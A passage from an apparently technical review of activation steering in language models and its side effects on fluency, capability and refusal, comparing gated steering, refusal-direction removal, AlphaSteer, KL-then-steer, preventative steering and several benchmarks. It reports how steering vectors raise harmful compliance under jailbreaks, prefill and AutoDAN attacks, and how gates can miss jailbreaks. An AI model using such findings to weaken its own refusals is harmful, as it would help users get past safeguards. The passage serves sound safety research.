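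The similarity is the cosine between the activation and its projection on c. To find c for harmful prompts, they generated 90 prompts for each of 45 categories of harm, paired each prompt with a harmless instruction, and took the main direction separating the two groups. A search then picks the layer, the threshold θ, and whether the condition is met when the similarity is above or below θ. Several conditions can be joined with "or", for example to refuse prompts that involve either adult content or stereotypes.

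In one CAST example, a small Qwen model with the refusal vector always on refused to name two countries that use the euro. With CAST's gate, which applies the vector only to prompts that trigger it, the model tried to answer. The gate doesn't change the vector or its strength, so CAST prevents damage only on prompts that don't trigger it.

According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the official version of CAST checks the condition only while the model reads the prompt, to save computation. It therefore can't respond if an answer becomes harmful halfway through.

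### Steering only some tokens

Per-token gates keep checking as the model writes. *Right Token, Right Time* steers the tokens whose activations point least toward the target behavior. Its simpler gate, CFP, steers whenever the projection falls below a threshold. Another gate, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. It calculates how far the projection lies below a desired level, e, and a running average of that shortfall, ē, and steers with probability

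p(t) = p₀ + k₁e + k₂ē, limited to between 0 and 1

A single low token therefore has less influence than a sustained drift. When half its tokens were steered against toxicity, Gemma 2 2B had a perplexity of 24.5 with CFP and 23.9 with CLABS, compared with 30.2 when the tokens were chosen at random. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 when every token was steered. At the smallest shares of steered tokens, both gates also changed the target behavior two to three times as much as steering random tokens did. Every steered run used the same strength, so these results show that the choice of tokens matters, but not that a gate works better than applying a weaker vector to every token.

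Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, ran that comparison. Their gate is a small classifier at each layer, trained on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. It turns each activation into a number g between 0 and 1, which scales the push:

h′ = h + g(h)αv

They varied the strength of each method and plotted toxicity against MMLU accuracy and against perplexity on Wikipedia. At any given level of toxicity, the gated vector had higher accuracy and lower perplexity than the constant one. The table shows the lowest toxicity each method reached without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. MERA is an earlier method that also adjusts the strength for each token.

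| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Constant vector | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Constant vector with per-token gate | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |

This is the best evidence that a gate can improve on a well-tuned constant vector, although MERA was no better overall and CAST did much worse in Gemma. The test was easy for gates, however, because Wikipedia articles and exam questions are very different from toxic text. A harder test would use harmless text that resembles toxic text, such as a news report about hate speech.

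The selective honesty steering in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* also faced a tuned constant vector. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B roles in which they had made a mistake, with instructions to hide it, and steered them toward honesty. A classifier trained on honest and dishonest answers supplies a direction v of length 1 and a boundary m. Tokens whose projection ρ = h · v is at or above m are left alone. For the others, the researchers compared two rules:

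- Target rule: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v, which moves the projection to a fixed value s typical of honest answers.
- Mirror rule: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v, which reflects the projection across the boundary when α = 1 and pushes it further when α is larger.

Each method used the layer and strength that gave the highest honesty while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. Honesty in Llama rose from about 23 out of 100 to between 62 and 77, depending on the method. The methods differed more in their side effects. On general instructions, Llama's steered answers beat its unsteered ones 42% of the time with the mirror rule, but only 9% of the time with the constant vector (50% would mean no loss). In longer conversations, the constant vector also caused much more repetition than either rule.

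The tuning was for honesty and coherence rather than the quality of general answers, so a weaker constant vector might have preserved more quality while reducing honesty only slightly. The sweep by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues is therefore the stricter test.

### When the gate is wrong

The target rule did as badly as the constant vector on Llama's general answers, winning about 9% of comparisons, because many ordinary tokens have projections near or below the honesty boundary. Suppose the boundary is 0 and the target is 5. A neutral token at −0.1 then gets a push of 5.1 under the target rule, but only 0.8 under the mirror rule with α = 4. In Qwen, the target rule preserved general ability, so the same gate can work in one model and fail in another. Making the push proportional to the distance from the boundary limits the harm when the gate selects tokens that don't need steering.

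If few prompts need steering, even a fairly accurate gate can switch on mostly for prompts that don't need it. For example, a gate might detect 95% of harmful requests and wrongly react to 3% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, it switches on for 95 of them and for 297 harmless ones, so about three quarters of the requests it steers are harmless. Researchers usually tune gates to maximize the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests detected with the share of detections that are correct. *PatchBench* set up CAST this way. The gate in the example has an F1 score of 0.96 on a test set that is half harmful, but 0.39 on the 10,000 requests. Researchers should therefore set the threshold on a mix of prompts like the one the model will receive.

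Gates that detect harmful requests from activations may miss jailbreaks, because in Goyal and Daumé's plots jailbroken requests lay closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. Missing a harmful request leaves the model unchanged if the gate applies a vector that strengthens refusal. But if the gate is meant to withhold a vector that weakens refusal, a miss means the vector is applied in full to a harmful request. Gates need testing on plain harmful, jailbroken and borderline requests to measure how often they switch on for each.

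Unchanged benchmark scores may mean only that the gate stayed off. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless stand-in for toxic content. The model with a constant vector continued the opening of a fairy tale with programming jargon, while the gated model wrote a normal story. But when the prompt was about a monkey that eats bananas, the gated model avoided the fruit and wrote nonsense such as "He lives in the file". Evaluations therefore have to measure fluency and accuracy separately on the inputs that switch the gate on.

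## Reducing damage by changing the vector or the model

Gates, clamps and lower steering strengths can't remove an unwanted concept from the vector. Researchers have tried to fix this by editing the vector, replacing it with a function that stays close to zero on ordinary prompts, training the model to tolerate the vector, and using the vector only during fine-tuning. They have mostly tried to preserve refusal, and have checked fluency or unrelated behaviors much less often.

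### Removing the refusal direction

If a steering vector weakens refusal because it points partly against the refusal direction, the obvious repair is to take that part out. With r as the refusal direction, scaled to length 1:

v* = v − r(r · v)

Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8) and v is (1, −2). Their dot product is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so adding v moves an activation one unit against refusal. Subtracting −1 times r from v gives v* = (1.6, −1.2), and its dot product with r is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0. The subtraction also shortens the vector from 2.24 to 2, so the last step is to multiply v* by 1.12 to restore the original length.

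This repair helped only a little in the safety audit by Li and colleagues. Li and Kasneci tested it again in their follow-up, which also appeared under the title *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*. They used vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility, at a multiplier of 1. The table shows harmful compliance rates averaged over the three vectors, for plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The last column is for their own method.

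| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction undid 45% of the increase in the 14-billion-parameter model, but only about 15% in the other two. Li and Kasneci's explanation is that refusal depends on several directions that work independently, and the standard one isn't necessarily the one through which a given vector causes harm. Later layers can also transform what remains of the vector so that it reduces refusal.

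### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci's method, Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering, uses training to find the direction to remove from v. It shares the acronym CAST with conditional activation steering, an unrelated method. Training starts with a random direction of length 1, removes it from v, restores the vector's length and computes three losses. It then adjusts the direction to reduce these losses, without changing the model's weights.

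Two of the losses use a short list of tokens that are common in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". If two versions of the model give a refusal token s the probabilities p(s) and q(s), then

D(p, q) = Σ p(s) × log( p(s) / q(s) ), summed over the refusal tokens

For example, if the unsteered model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.8 and the steered model gives it 0.4, that token contributes 0.8 × ln 2 = 0.55. The three losses are:

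- Safety loss: D(unsteered, steered with v*) on harmful prompts, over the first four tokens of the unsteered model's answer. It rises when steering makes refusal less likely.
- False refusal loss: D(steered with v*, unsteered) on harmless prompts that sound harmful. It rises when steering makes refusal more likely.
- Effect loss: the KL divergence between the model's predictions with v* and with v, over 16 tokens, on prompts that bring out the target behavior. It rises as the new vector's effect departs from the old one's.

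The goal is to minimize the safety loss while keeping the effect loss below a small tolerance ε and the false refusal loss at or below zero. The method combines all three into one total:

total = safety loss + λ₁(effect loss − ε) + λ₂(false refusal loss)

Training alternates between two steps. The primal step changes the direction so as to lower the total. The dual step updates each weight λ according to how far its loss is from its limit, with a step size η:

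λ ← max(0, λ + η(loss − limit))

Each weight grows while its limit is violated and shrinks when the limit is met with room to spare, so researchers don't have to tune the weights by hand for every vector. The procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best direction or meet the limits exactly. Training each vector took 90 to 120 minutes on one GPU.

The results also held for three automated attacks that were not part of the training. Under one of these, AutoDAN, the original vectors raised the 14-billion-parameter model's harmful compliance by 47.7 points at a multiplier of 1.5, and the corrected ones by 1.4 points. But these are averages over three vectors. In Llama, the corrected corrigibility vector still raised harmful compliance at that multiplier by 5 to 12.5 points in six of the seven conditions, compared with 28 to 52 points for the original.

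In both Qwen models, the corrected vectors brought harmful compliance below its unsteered level. The safety loss becomes negative when steering makes refusal more likely than it was without steering, so training favors vectors that go beyond repairing the damage. In the smaller Qwen model, both adding and subtracting the corrected vectors reduced harmful compliance under most jailbreaks. A shift along a single refusal direction couldn't reduce compliance both ways, so the training probably does more than remove a harmful component.

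Li and Kasneci also tried dropping the two limits, using the corrigibility vector in Llama. All figures are changes from the unsteered model.

| Vector | Harmful compliance (points) | Target behavior (0–10 scale) | False refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Corrected with both limits | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
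| No limit on lost effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without the limits, the method makes the model safer mainly by making it refuse, so a low harmful compliance rate alone is weak evidence that it works. False refusals on XSTest rose at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level when both limits were applied.

The corrected vectors kept the full target effect on average in Qwen 7B and Llama, and 88% of it in the 14-billion-parameter model. Weaker vectors are usually safer, but that probably doesn't explain much of the improvement in the 14-billion-parameter model. With a stricter tolerance, the corrected power-seeking vector kept 93% of its effect in that model, and harmful compliance was still 2.7 points below the unsteered level.

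Capability loss stayed about the same. At a multiplier of 1, Llama lost 5.6 to 6.8 points on GSM8K with the original vectors and 6.2 to 7.2 with the corrected ones. Differences on MMLU, TriviaQA and a test of instruction following were also mostly small and went in both directions. The damage to refusal and to reasoning therefore seems to have different sources. Li and Kasneci did not measure perplexity, repetition or spillover into untargeted traits. Spillover is worth checking because restoring the vector's length after the removal slightly enlarges all its remaining components.

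Each vector also needs its own training run. When Li and Kasneci averaged the three learned directions and removed the average from a sycophancy vector, the vector still raised harmful compliance by 4.7 points, down from 10.6. Removing a direction trained for that vector brought harmful compliance 5.5 points below the unsteered level. The same treatment worked on a vector for short answers, which had raised harmful compliance by 8 points despite having no obvious connection with refusal.

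### Leaving ordinary prompts unchanged

A developer who adds a refusal vector to resist jailbreaks has the opposite problem, because the model starts refusing harmless requests. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with a matrix M that computes a different push for each activation:

h′ = h + αMh

Ideally, Mh is zero for harmless prompts and equals the refusal vector r for harmful ones. The method builds M in four steps:

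1. Record activations for about 14,000 harmless prompts and make them the columns of a matrix H. The directions perpendicular to every column form what mathematicians call the (left) null space of H.
2. Find those directions from the decomposition HHᵀ = UΛUᵀ. Each column of U is a direction, and the matching number in Λ shows how far the harmless activations extend along it. Put the directions with a value of zero into a matrix Û and compute P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying an activation by P keeps only the part that lies in the null space, so PH = 0.
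3. Write M as BP. Then MH = BPH = 0 for any matrix B, so harmless prompts are safe whatever the next step does.
4. Choose B so that harmful activations produce r. With 2,000 harmful activations as the columns of G, and a matrix R in which every column is r, minimize ‖BPG − R‖² + c‖BP‖². The second term, weighted by c, discourages large entries.

The last step has an exact solution, in which ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, a generalized matrix inverse:

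B = RGᵀP (PGGᵀP + cP)⁺

Suppose activations have two dimensions, the harmless ones are (5, 0) and (8, 0), and a harmful one is (6, 2). P sets the first number to zero, so the harmless activations become (0, 0) and the harmful one becomes (0, 2). If B turns (0, 2) into r, the method adds r to the harmful activation and nothing to the harmless ones. But an unusual harmless prompt with the activation (6, 0.5) would get a quarter of r. The method therefore protects harmless prompts only to the extent that they resemble the ones in H.

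The null space is only approximate, because Sheng and colleagues treat the 60% of directions with the smallest values as if those values were zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, between 95.9% and 99.3% of the squared length of harmless test activations lay in the other 40%. The component in the 60% still had 8% to 20% of an activation's length, so steering slightly changes the activations of harmless prompts too.

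The method raised the share of jailbreaks refused from less than half to more than 90% in three models. A constant refusal vector blocked nearly all of them, at a much higher price:

| Model | Steering | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Win rate on general instructions | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 92.4% | 50.0% | 45% | 81% |
| | Constant vector | 4.0% | 10.4% | 37% | 65% |
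| | AlphaSteer | 91.2% | 48.1% | 46% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 97.2% | 50.0% | 67% | 96% |
| | Constant vector | 71.6% | 4.5% | 2% | 1% |
| | AlphaSteer | 95.6% | 48.1% | 65% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 82.0% | 50.0% | 44% | 79% |
| | Constant vector | 6.0% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 79.2% | 48.5% | 43% | 79% |

The two math tests had only 100 questions each, which is enough to rule out a collapse but not a loss of several points. The protection depends on how much harmless data goes into H. With 3,000 prompts, Llama answered 58% of the harmless XSTest requests, and its MATH score fell to 37%. Treating 99% of directions as the null space lowered its GSM8K score to 33%. A developer would therefore need to build H from prompts like those the model will receive, then test the result on other prompts.

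Sheng and colleagues did not test factual knowledge, repetition or spillover. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues measured MMLU accuracy when they compared AlphaSteer with their own per-token gate. The gate gave better trade-offs in all three models they tried, and AlphaSteer lost the most accuracy in Qwen 2.5 7B. They were promoting a competing method, but their result is a reason not to assume that the null space protects every ability.

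AlphaSteer suits refusal because the prompts that need steering differ from the ones that don't. It is much less useful for changing a model's tone or honesty on everyday requests, because it doesn't steer the model on those prompts.

### Training the model to tolerate the vector

If steering does damage because later layers receive unfamiliar activations, training on steered activations should help. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, tested an early version of this idea called KL-then-steer. They fine-tuned a model so that its steered predictions on ordinary requests matched the original model's unsteered ones:

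loss = average of KL(steered model's predictions ‖ original model's predictions)

The average covers ordinary requests and many steering vectors. Stickland and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 200,000 chat examples. For most batches, they sampled a vector for a concept such as crime and gave it a random strength and sign. They left about one batch in eight unsteered so that the model would also keep its normal abilities.

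If taken to its limit, this training would cancel the effect of every vector, including the intended one. Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on jailbreaks, and they attribute this to the training data containing mostly ordinary requests.

They then steered both models with a vector for harmlessness. They measured general ability with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 gives each of 80 multi-turn conversations a score out of 10. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and has the model continue it.

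| Model | Steering strength | MT-Bench | Successful jailbreaks | Successful prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6.53 | 20.3% | 92% |
| Original | 0.5 | 6.05 | 19.3% | 86% |
| Original | 0.75 | 4.67 | 17.6% | 74% |
| After KL-then-steer training | 0 | 6.63 | 20.4% | 90% |
| After KL-then-steer training | 0.5 | 6.43 | 17.7% | 88% |
| After KL-then-steer training | 0.75 | 5.17 | 17.6% | 74% |

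Steering at a strength of 0.5 lowered the original score of 6.53 by 0.48 points without the training and by 0.10 points with it. At a strength of 0.75, the drop was 1.86 points without the training and 1.36 with it. The training therefore undid most of the damage from moderate steering but only about a quarter of the damage from strong steering, which was needed to stop more prefill attacks.

The paper's best-known result, preventing 44% of jailbreaks, comes from combining KL-then-steer with ordinary fine-tuning for harmlessness. KL-then-steer alone, at a strength of 0.5, lowered jailbreak success from 20.3% to 17.7%, a reduction of 13%. Fine-tuning alone lowered it to 14.3%, and the combination lowered it to 13.5%, a reduction of a third, so most of the added safety came from the fine-tuning. A version of the combination with a much smaller fine-tuning adapter reached 10.6%, a reduction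 of 48%, but had a lower MT-Bench score.

The same trained model also did better than the original when steered with a vector against sycophancy, which was made from different data. This is a better argument for the method. At a strength of 1, the original model chose the user's suggested answer 41% of the time and the correct one 37% of the time. The trained model chose the user's answer 35% of the time and the correct one 41% of the time, and its MT-Bench score was also higher. Stickland and colleagues did not measure false refusals separately or test whether the vector changed traits it wasn't meant to change.

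In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) change a smaller part of the model. They replace the MLP at the steered layer with a substitute trained to keep the target behavior steerable, preserve other behaviors during steering, and leave the unsteered model working as before. They then freeze the substitute and fit steering vectors. For vectors fitted without regard to safety, the success rate of harmful requests from datasets not used in training fell from 42.5% to 14.4% in Gemma 3 4B and from 35.0% to 12.9% in Gemma 3 12B. The same substitute can protect vectors produced by several steering methods, whereas Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering has to repair each vector separately.

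### Steering only during fine-tuning

Preventative steering, which Tang and colleagues tested for its effect on refusal, adds the vector only during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in their work on persona vectors, which are mean-difference vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, malice or a tendency to invent facts. They compute each vector from two sets of answers, one from a model prompted to show the trait and one from the same model prompted to show its opposite.

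Adding a trait's vector during fine-tuning can keep a model from learning that trait, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the trait is at level 5 in the training data and level 0 in the model. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the model to 5. If the vector supplies 5 during training, the model already fits the data, so it stays at 0 once the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 8, training lowers the model to −3 to compensate.

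Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found such a reversal when they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on malicious advice. The gradient, which determines how training changes the model, normally pushed activations further along the vector for malice, but it pushed them back when the vector was added. The fine-tuned model scored about 33 for malice on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 92 without the vector. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%, so the protection depends on the vector's direction. The reversal can't be the whole explanation, because the protection weakened but didn't disappear when Grant and colleagues removed the reversed part of the gradient.

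The best evidence that steering during fine-tuning causes less damage than ordinary steering is a fact-learning test by Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each written as 20 different questions and answers. Because this kind of training can also make a model more likely to make up facts, they steered against that behavior either during fine-tuning or afterwards. For each method, they chose the strength that returned the behavior to its original level.

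| Model | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 93% |
| Fine-tuned, then steered at inference | 37% |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 79% |

The comparison is fair because both methods had the same effect on the target behavior. Inference-time steering also lowered MMLU accuracy substantially, while preventative steering hardly changed it. The drop to 37% may have occurred because a vector against unsupported claims also suppresses recently learned facts, about which the model may be less confident. Reading the wrong answers would show whether steering removed the facts or only kept the model from stating them.

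The fall from 93% to 79% under preventative steering means that the model failed to learn about one in seven of the facts it would otherwise have known, though Chen and Arditi call the method's side effects minor. Grant and colleagues found a larger loss. They wrote all the malicious training answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective defense should let the model learn. The undefended model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, and the model trained with the vector wrote 50.8%. Stronger steering blocked almost all the malice but also most of the capitals. Anyone who uses the method should therefore test whether the model learned what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) does this for nine training setups, comparing how strongly each model shows the unwanted trait with how well it learned the wanted one.

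Preventative steering can also change a model even when the training data are harmless. After fine-tuning on correct medical answers, Chen and Arditi's steered models scored close to zero for sycophancy and for inventing facts, lower than before training. This drop may be welcome, but nobody has shown that preventative steering preserves the traits a developer wants to keep.

Refusal also changes, and not only in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When Tang and colleagues added the vector for invented facts during fine-tuning, harmful compliance on HarmBench also fell from 61% to 22% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 91% to 6% in Qwen 2.5 14B. Most of the drop came at strengths that left the target trait above 96%. Even at the highest strength, the trait stayed at 70% or more in every model.

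That seems to conflict with the fact-learning test, in which the same kind of steering completely removed the extra invention, but the experiments differed. Tang and colleagues steered one layer and used data meant to teach invention, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer and used true facts. Neither group measured both refusal and new learning in the same models, so it isn't known whether a setting that preserves one also preserves the other.

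## Weighing steering against prompting and fine-tuning

No remedy removes every side effect of steering, so before using a steering vector, it makes sense to check whether a prompt or fine-tuning would produce the same change with less damage. Many published comparisons can't show this, because the methods didn't change the target behavior by the same amount. For example, the prompts that Sprejer and colleagues tested preserved MMLU accuracy but barely changed the behavior.

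### Comparing methods at equal effect

The invented numbers below show how testing each method at only one strength can reverse a ranking.

| Method | Change in target behavior (points) | Loss on math problems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vector A, strength 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Vector A, strength 2 | 40 | 5 |
| Vector A, strength 3 | 60 | 14 |
| Vector B, strength 1 | 40 | 3 |
| Vector B, strength 2 | 60 | 8 |
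| Prompt | 50 | 2 |

Vector B is the better choice because it causes less loss than vector A for the same effect. A 40-point change comes with a 3-point loss using B and a 5-point loss using A, and the difference is larger for a 60-point change. A looks safer at strength 1, where its loss is 1 point and B's is 3, but it has only half of B's effect at that strength.

Plotting side effects against effect shows this. Each vector traces a curve as its strength rises, and the lower curve is better at any given effect. The prompt is a single point with an effect of 50. At that effect, linear interpolation between the measured points gives a loss of 9.5 for A and 5.5 for B, so the prompt has the smallest loss. Someone who needs a change of 60 points would have to use B or find a stronger prompt.

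Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, turn this into a formula:

cost at equal effect = accuracy without steering − accuracy at strength α*

Here α* is the strength at which the effect reaches a fixed level, usually half the largest measured effect. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, sentiment vectors at that strength lowered GSM8K scores by 2 to 5 points. Compressing the models to eight bits barely changed the size of this drop. However, compressing Mistral 7B to four bits lowered its accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering, so the unsteered baseline has to come from the version of the model that people will use.

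Bhandari and Wade also found that failed answers can distort such a comparison. When they steered the length of a model's reasoning, they recorded a length of zero if every answer failed to finish or fell into repetition. Collapse therefore counted as the largest effect, which put the half-effect level at the edge of collapse. The measured loss averaged 53 points where at least 30% of answers near that level failed, and 8 points where fewer than 5% did. Excluding steering strengths at which more than 10% of answers failed made the estimates much more stable.

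The other problem involved MMLU. Accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength when the vector was applied only at the last token position, and so only once per question. Steering all positions lowered accuracy from 80% to 36%.

### SteerScope

SteerScope, an evaluation suite by Yang and colleagues, covers the widest range of side effects. They built it to compare 19 activation steering methods, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. They applied these methods to the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, trying to make the models work each of 500 concepts into their answers. For each concept, they had 72 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair containing the concept and the other not. To save computation, they ran the slower benchmarks on only 50 of the concepts and full fine-tuning on only 20.

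The suite has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the concept appears, and three measure how well a method carries over to other languages and how much it depends on its training data. The remaining 11 measure side effects: relevance to the instruction, fluency, MMLU, the language-understanding test SuperGLUE, math, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, harmful compliance and false refusals. Yang and colleagues combine these 11 into one number:

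degradation = (unsteered score − steered score) ÷ range of the metric

composite = sum of the 11 degradations ÷ 11

For metrics where lower is better, such as harmful compliance, the order of subtraction is reversed. A composite of 0.10 means the metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their range.

In both models, no activation steering method had a larger effect than prompting without also having larger side effects. A language model wrote the prompt for each concept. The strongest steering method, A-PSR from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), learns to imitate the effect of a prompt, with a strength that varies by token. It raised the concept score, which runs from 0 to 2, by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12.

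Steering did not beat the prompt on both counts, though A-PSR had a larger effect than the prompt.

The table gives results for the 9-billion-parameter model from a separate test on 50 concepts. Each cell shows the change on English prompts, then the average change on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. All scores run from 0 to 2. Each adjustable method used the strength with the best combined score for concept, relevance and fluency.

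| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| Fixed, blunt prompt | 1.45 / 1.46 | 0.51 / 0.70 | −0.03 / −0.12 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.19 / 0.51 | 0.11 / 0.15 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| HyperSteer (a network that writes the vector) | 1.25 / 1.32 | 0.44 / 0.82 | 0.09 / 0.20 |
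| Mean-difference vector | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.30 / 0.44 | 0.23 / 0.27 |

Learned interventions generally had better trade-offs than simple directions such as mean-difference vectors. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because training, unlike taking a difference of averages, gives feedback on what the model writes. But training also makes steering much less convenient. A-PSR needed more examples than a mean-difference vector to approach its full effect, and it learns from a written prompt that a developer could simply use instead.

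Side effects grew in the other languages even when the effect on the target didn't. In the larger model, 14 of the 15 methods that clearly worked in English reduced the relevance of answers more in the other languages. The side effects were worse in the smaller model. With a mean-difference vector, its loss of fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in the other languages, while the concept score rose by 0.31 in both. The examples and steering strengths came from English, so a developer whose users write in other languages can't rely on English tests.

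Weak steering sometimes improved scores on other tests. Soo and colleagues had suggested that a little noise might help the model. Yang and colleagues tested this on MMLU by reversing the vectors in the smaller model, and the gains disappeared or became losses. If noise were the cause, the reversed vectors should have helped equally, so the gains probably come from an overlap between the steered concepts and the skills the test requires.

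### How much the ranking depends on the weights

The composite gives all 11 side effects equal weight, but a hospital and a game studio would weight them differently. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often some other method had both a larger effect and a smaller composite than the prompt.

| Kind of weights | Prompt unbeaten, 2B model | Prompt unbeaten, 9B model |
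|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Any combination equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Concentrated on a few metrics | 88.6% | 92.1% |

The conclusion hardly depends on weighting the metrics equally, but someone who cares about only one or two of them might still find a steering method that beats the prompt on those. The percentages are also calculated as if the measured scores were exact, so they don't account for errors from the judge or from the limited number of test questions.

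If harmful compliance rose by 55 points and nothing else changed, the composite would be only 0.05. Rankings by false refusals correlated weakly or negatively with rankings by most other metrics, so refusal needs a separate check whatever the composite is.

SteerScope may also understate how well steering works when its strength is carefully tuned. Every point on its curves uses one strength for all concepts, while a developer would tune the strength for a single vector. Prompting has no strength to tune, so this restriction doesn't affect its results.

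### Two other benchmarks

SteerScope takes its concepts and judging prompts from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark that tested the same two models. For each concept, *AxBench* chose the best of 14 strengths on five instructions and tested it on five others. The score is the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency ratings, and ranges from 0 to 2. Prompting averaged 0.89, three kinds of fine-tuning averaged 0.62 to 0.74, and the best steering method averaged 0.54. Mean-difference vectors averaged 0.24 and SAE features 0.17.

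AxBench chooses the steering strength separately for each concept, which is fairer to steering than SteerScope's rule, and prompting still did better. AxBench's main gap is that it doesn't measure knowledge, reasoning or safety under steering. A-PSR beats the prompt on AxBench's overall score, but no longer does when Yang and colleagues count the other side effects. The low ranking of SAE features is disputed. Wu and colleagues attribute part of it to poor feature labels, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

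Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, test whether a vector would be usable in a product. They choose one strength per method, keep it fixed and apply three pass-or-fail tests:

- Control: the average probability of the target answer must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15, with limits on how much results vary.
- Capability: average accuracy on four general benchmarks may fall by at most 2 points.
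- Robustness: at least 80% of the target probability must survive the worst of several changes to the prompt, such as assigning the model a role or encoding the question in Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits.

Full verdicts are available for two kinds of vector in four models, all steered toward refusal. None of the eight combinations passed the control test, four passed the capability test and one passed the robustness test. Some failures depend on where the thresholds were set. In Llama 2 7B, a mean-difference vector raised the probability of the refusing answer from 0.65 to 0.77, a useful increase but smaller than the threshold of 0.15.

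A vector from a trained classifier also reached 0.77 in the same model, so the two vectors can be compared at equal effect. The mean-difference vector raised benchmark accuracy by 1.5 points, while the classifier's vector lowered it by 11.3 points. Vectors from classifiers also scored below mean-difference vectors in AxBench. Training therefore seems to help more when it optimizes the text a model writes than when it only teaches a classifier to recognize a concept.

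FaithSteer-BENCH has no prompting baseline and doesn't measure fluency or safety side effects. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that testing a single steering strength can't show the full trade-off. They chose each strength to maximize control, without limiting capability loss, so a weaker setting might have passed the capability test. The benchmark's tests under changed prompts are valuable, though. Raj found a similar weakness when steering sycophancy with vectors made from questions on one subject, either politics or language research. When applied to the other subject, the vectors kept a median of 46.5% of their effect.

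### When steering is worth its cost

Whether steering or prompting works better depends partly on the behavior. Adding a named concept to an answer, as in SteerScope and AxBench, is easy to request in words, which favors prompting. Bas and Novak's study of 50 behaviors, which also appeared as *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), found that steering matched or exceeded prompting on personality and misalignment traits but did much worse at imitating public figures. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that steering could match or beat prompting on broad targets but fell further behind as the instructions became more specific.

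Steering also gives continuous control. A developer can raise a vector's strength by a tenth, whereas rewording a prompt has a less predictable effect. Yang and colleagues add that steering can produce larger effects than their prompt did. However, in the 9-billion-parameter model, their blunt prompt, which tells the model to include the concept even if it makes no sense, had a slightly larger effect than A-PSR. The blunt prompt also reduced relevance far more, so A-PSR was arguably the better way to get an effect of that size. In the smaller model, the blunt prompt gained only 0.77, compared with 1.31 for A-PSR. Nobody has tested whether a more carefully written forceful prompt would close the gap.

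Steering might also cost less if it stopped sooner. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, start from how an attention head reads earlier tokens. Its output is a weighted average of their contents c, with weights a:

output = (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …) ÷ (a₁ + a₂ + …)

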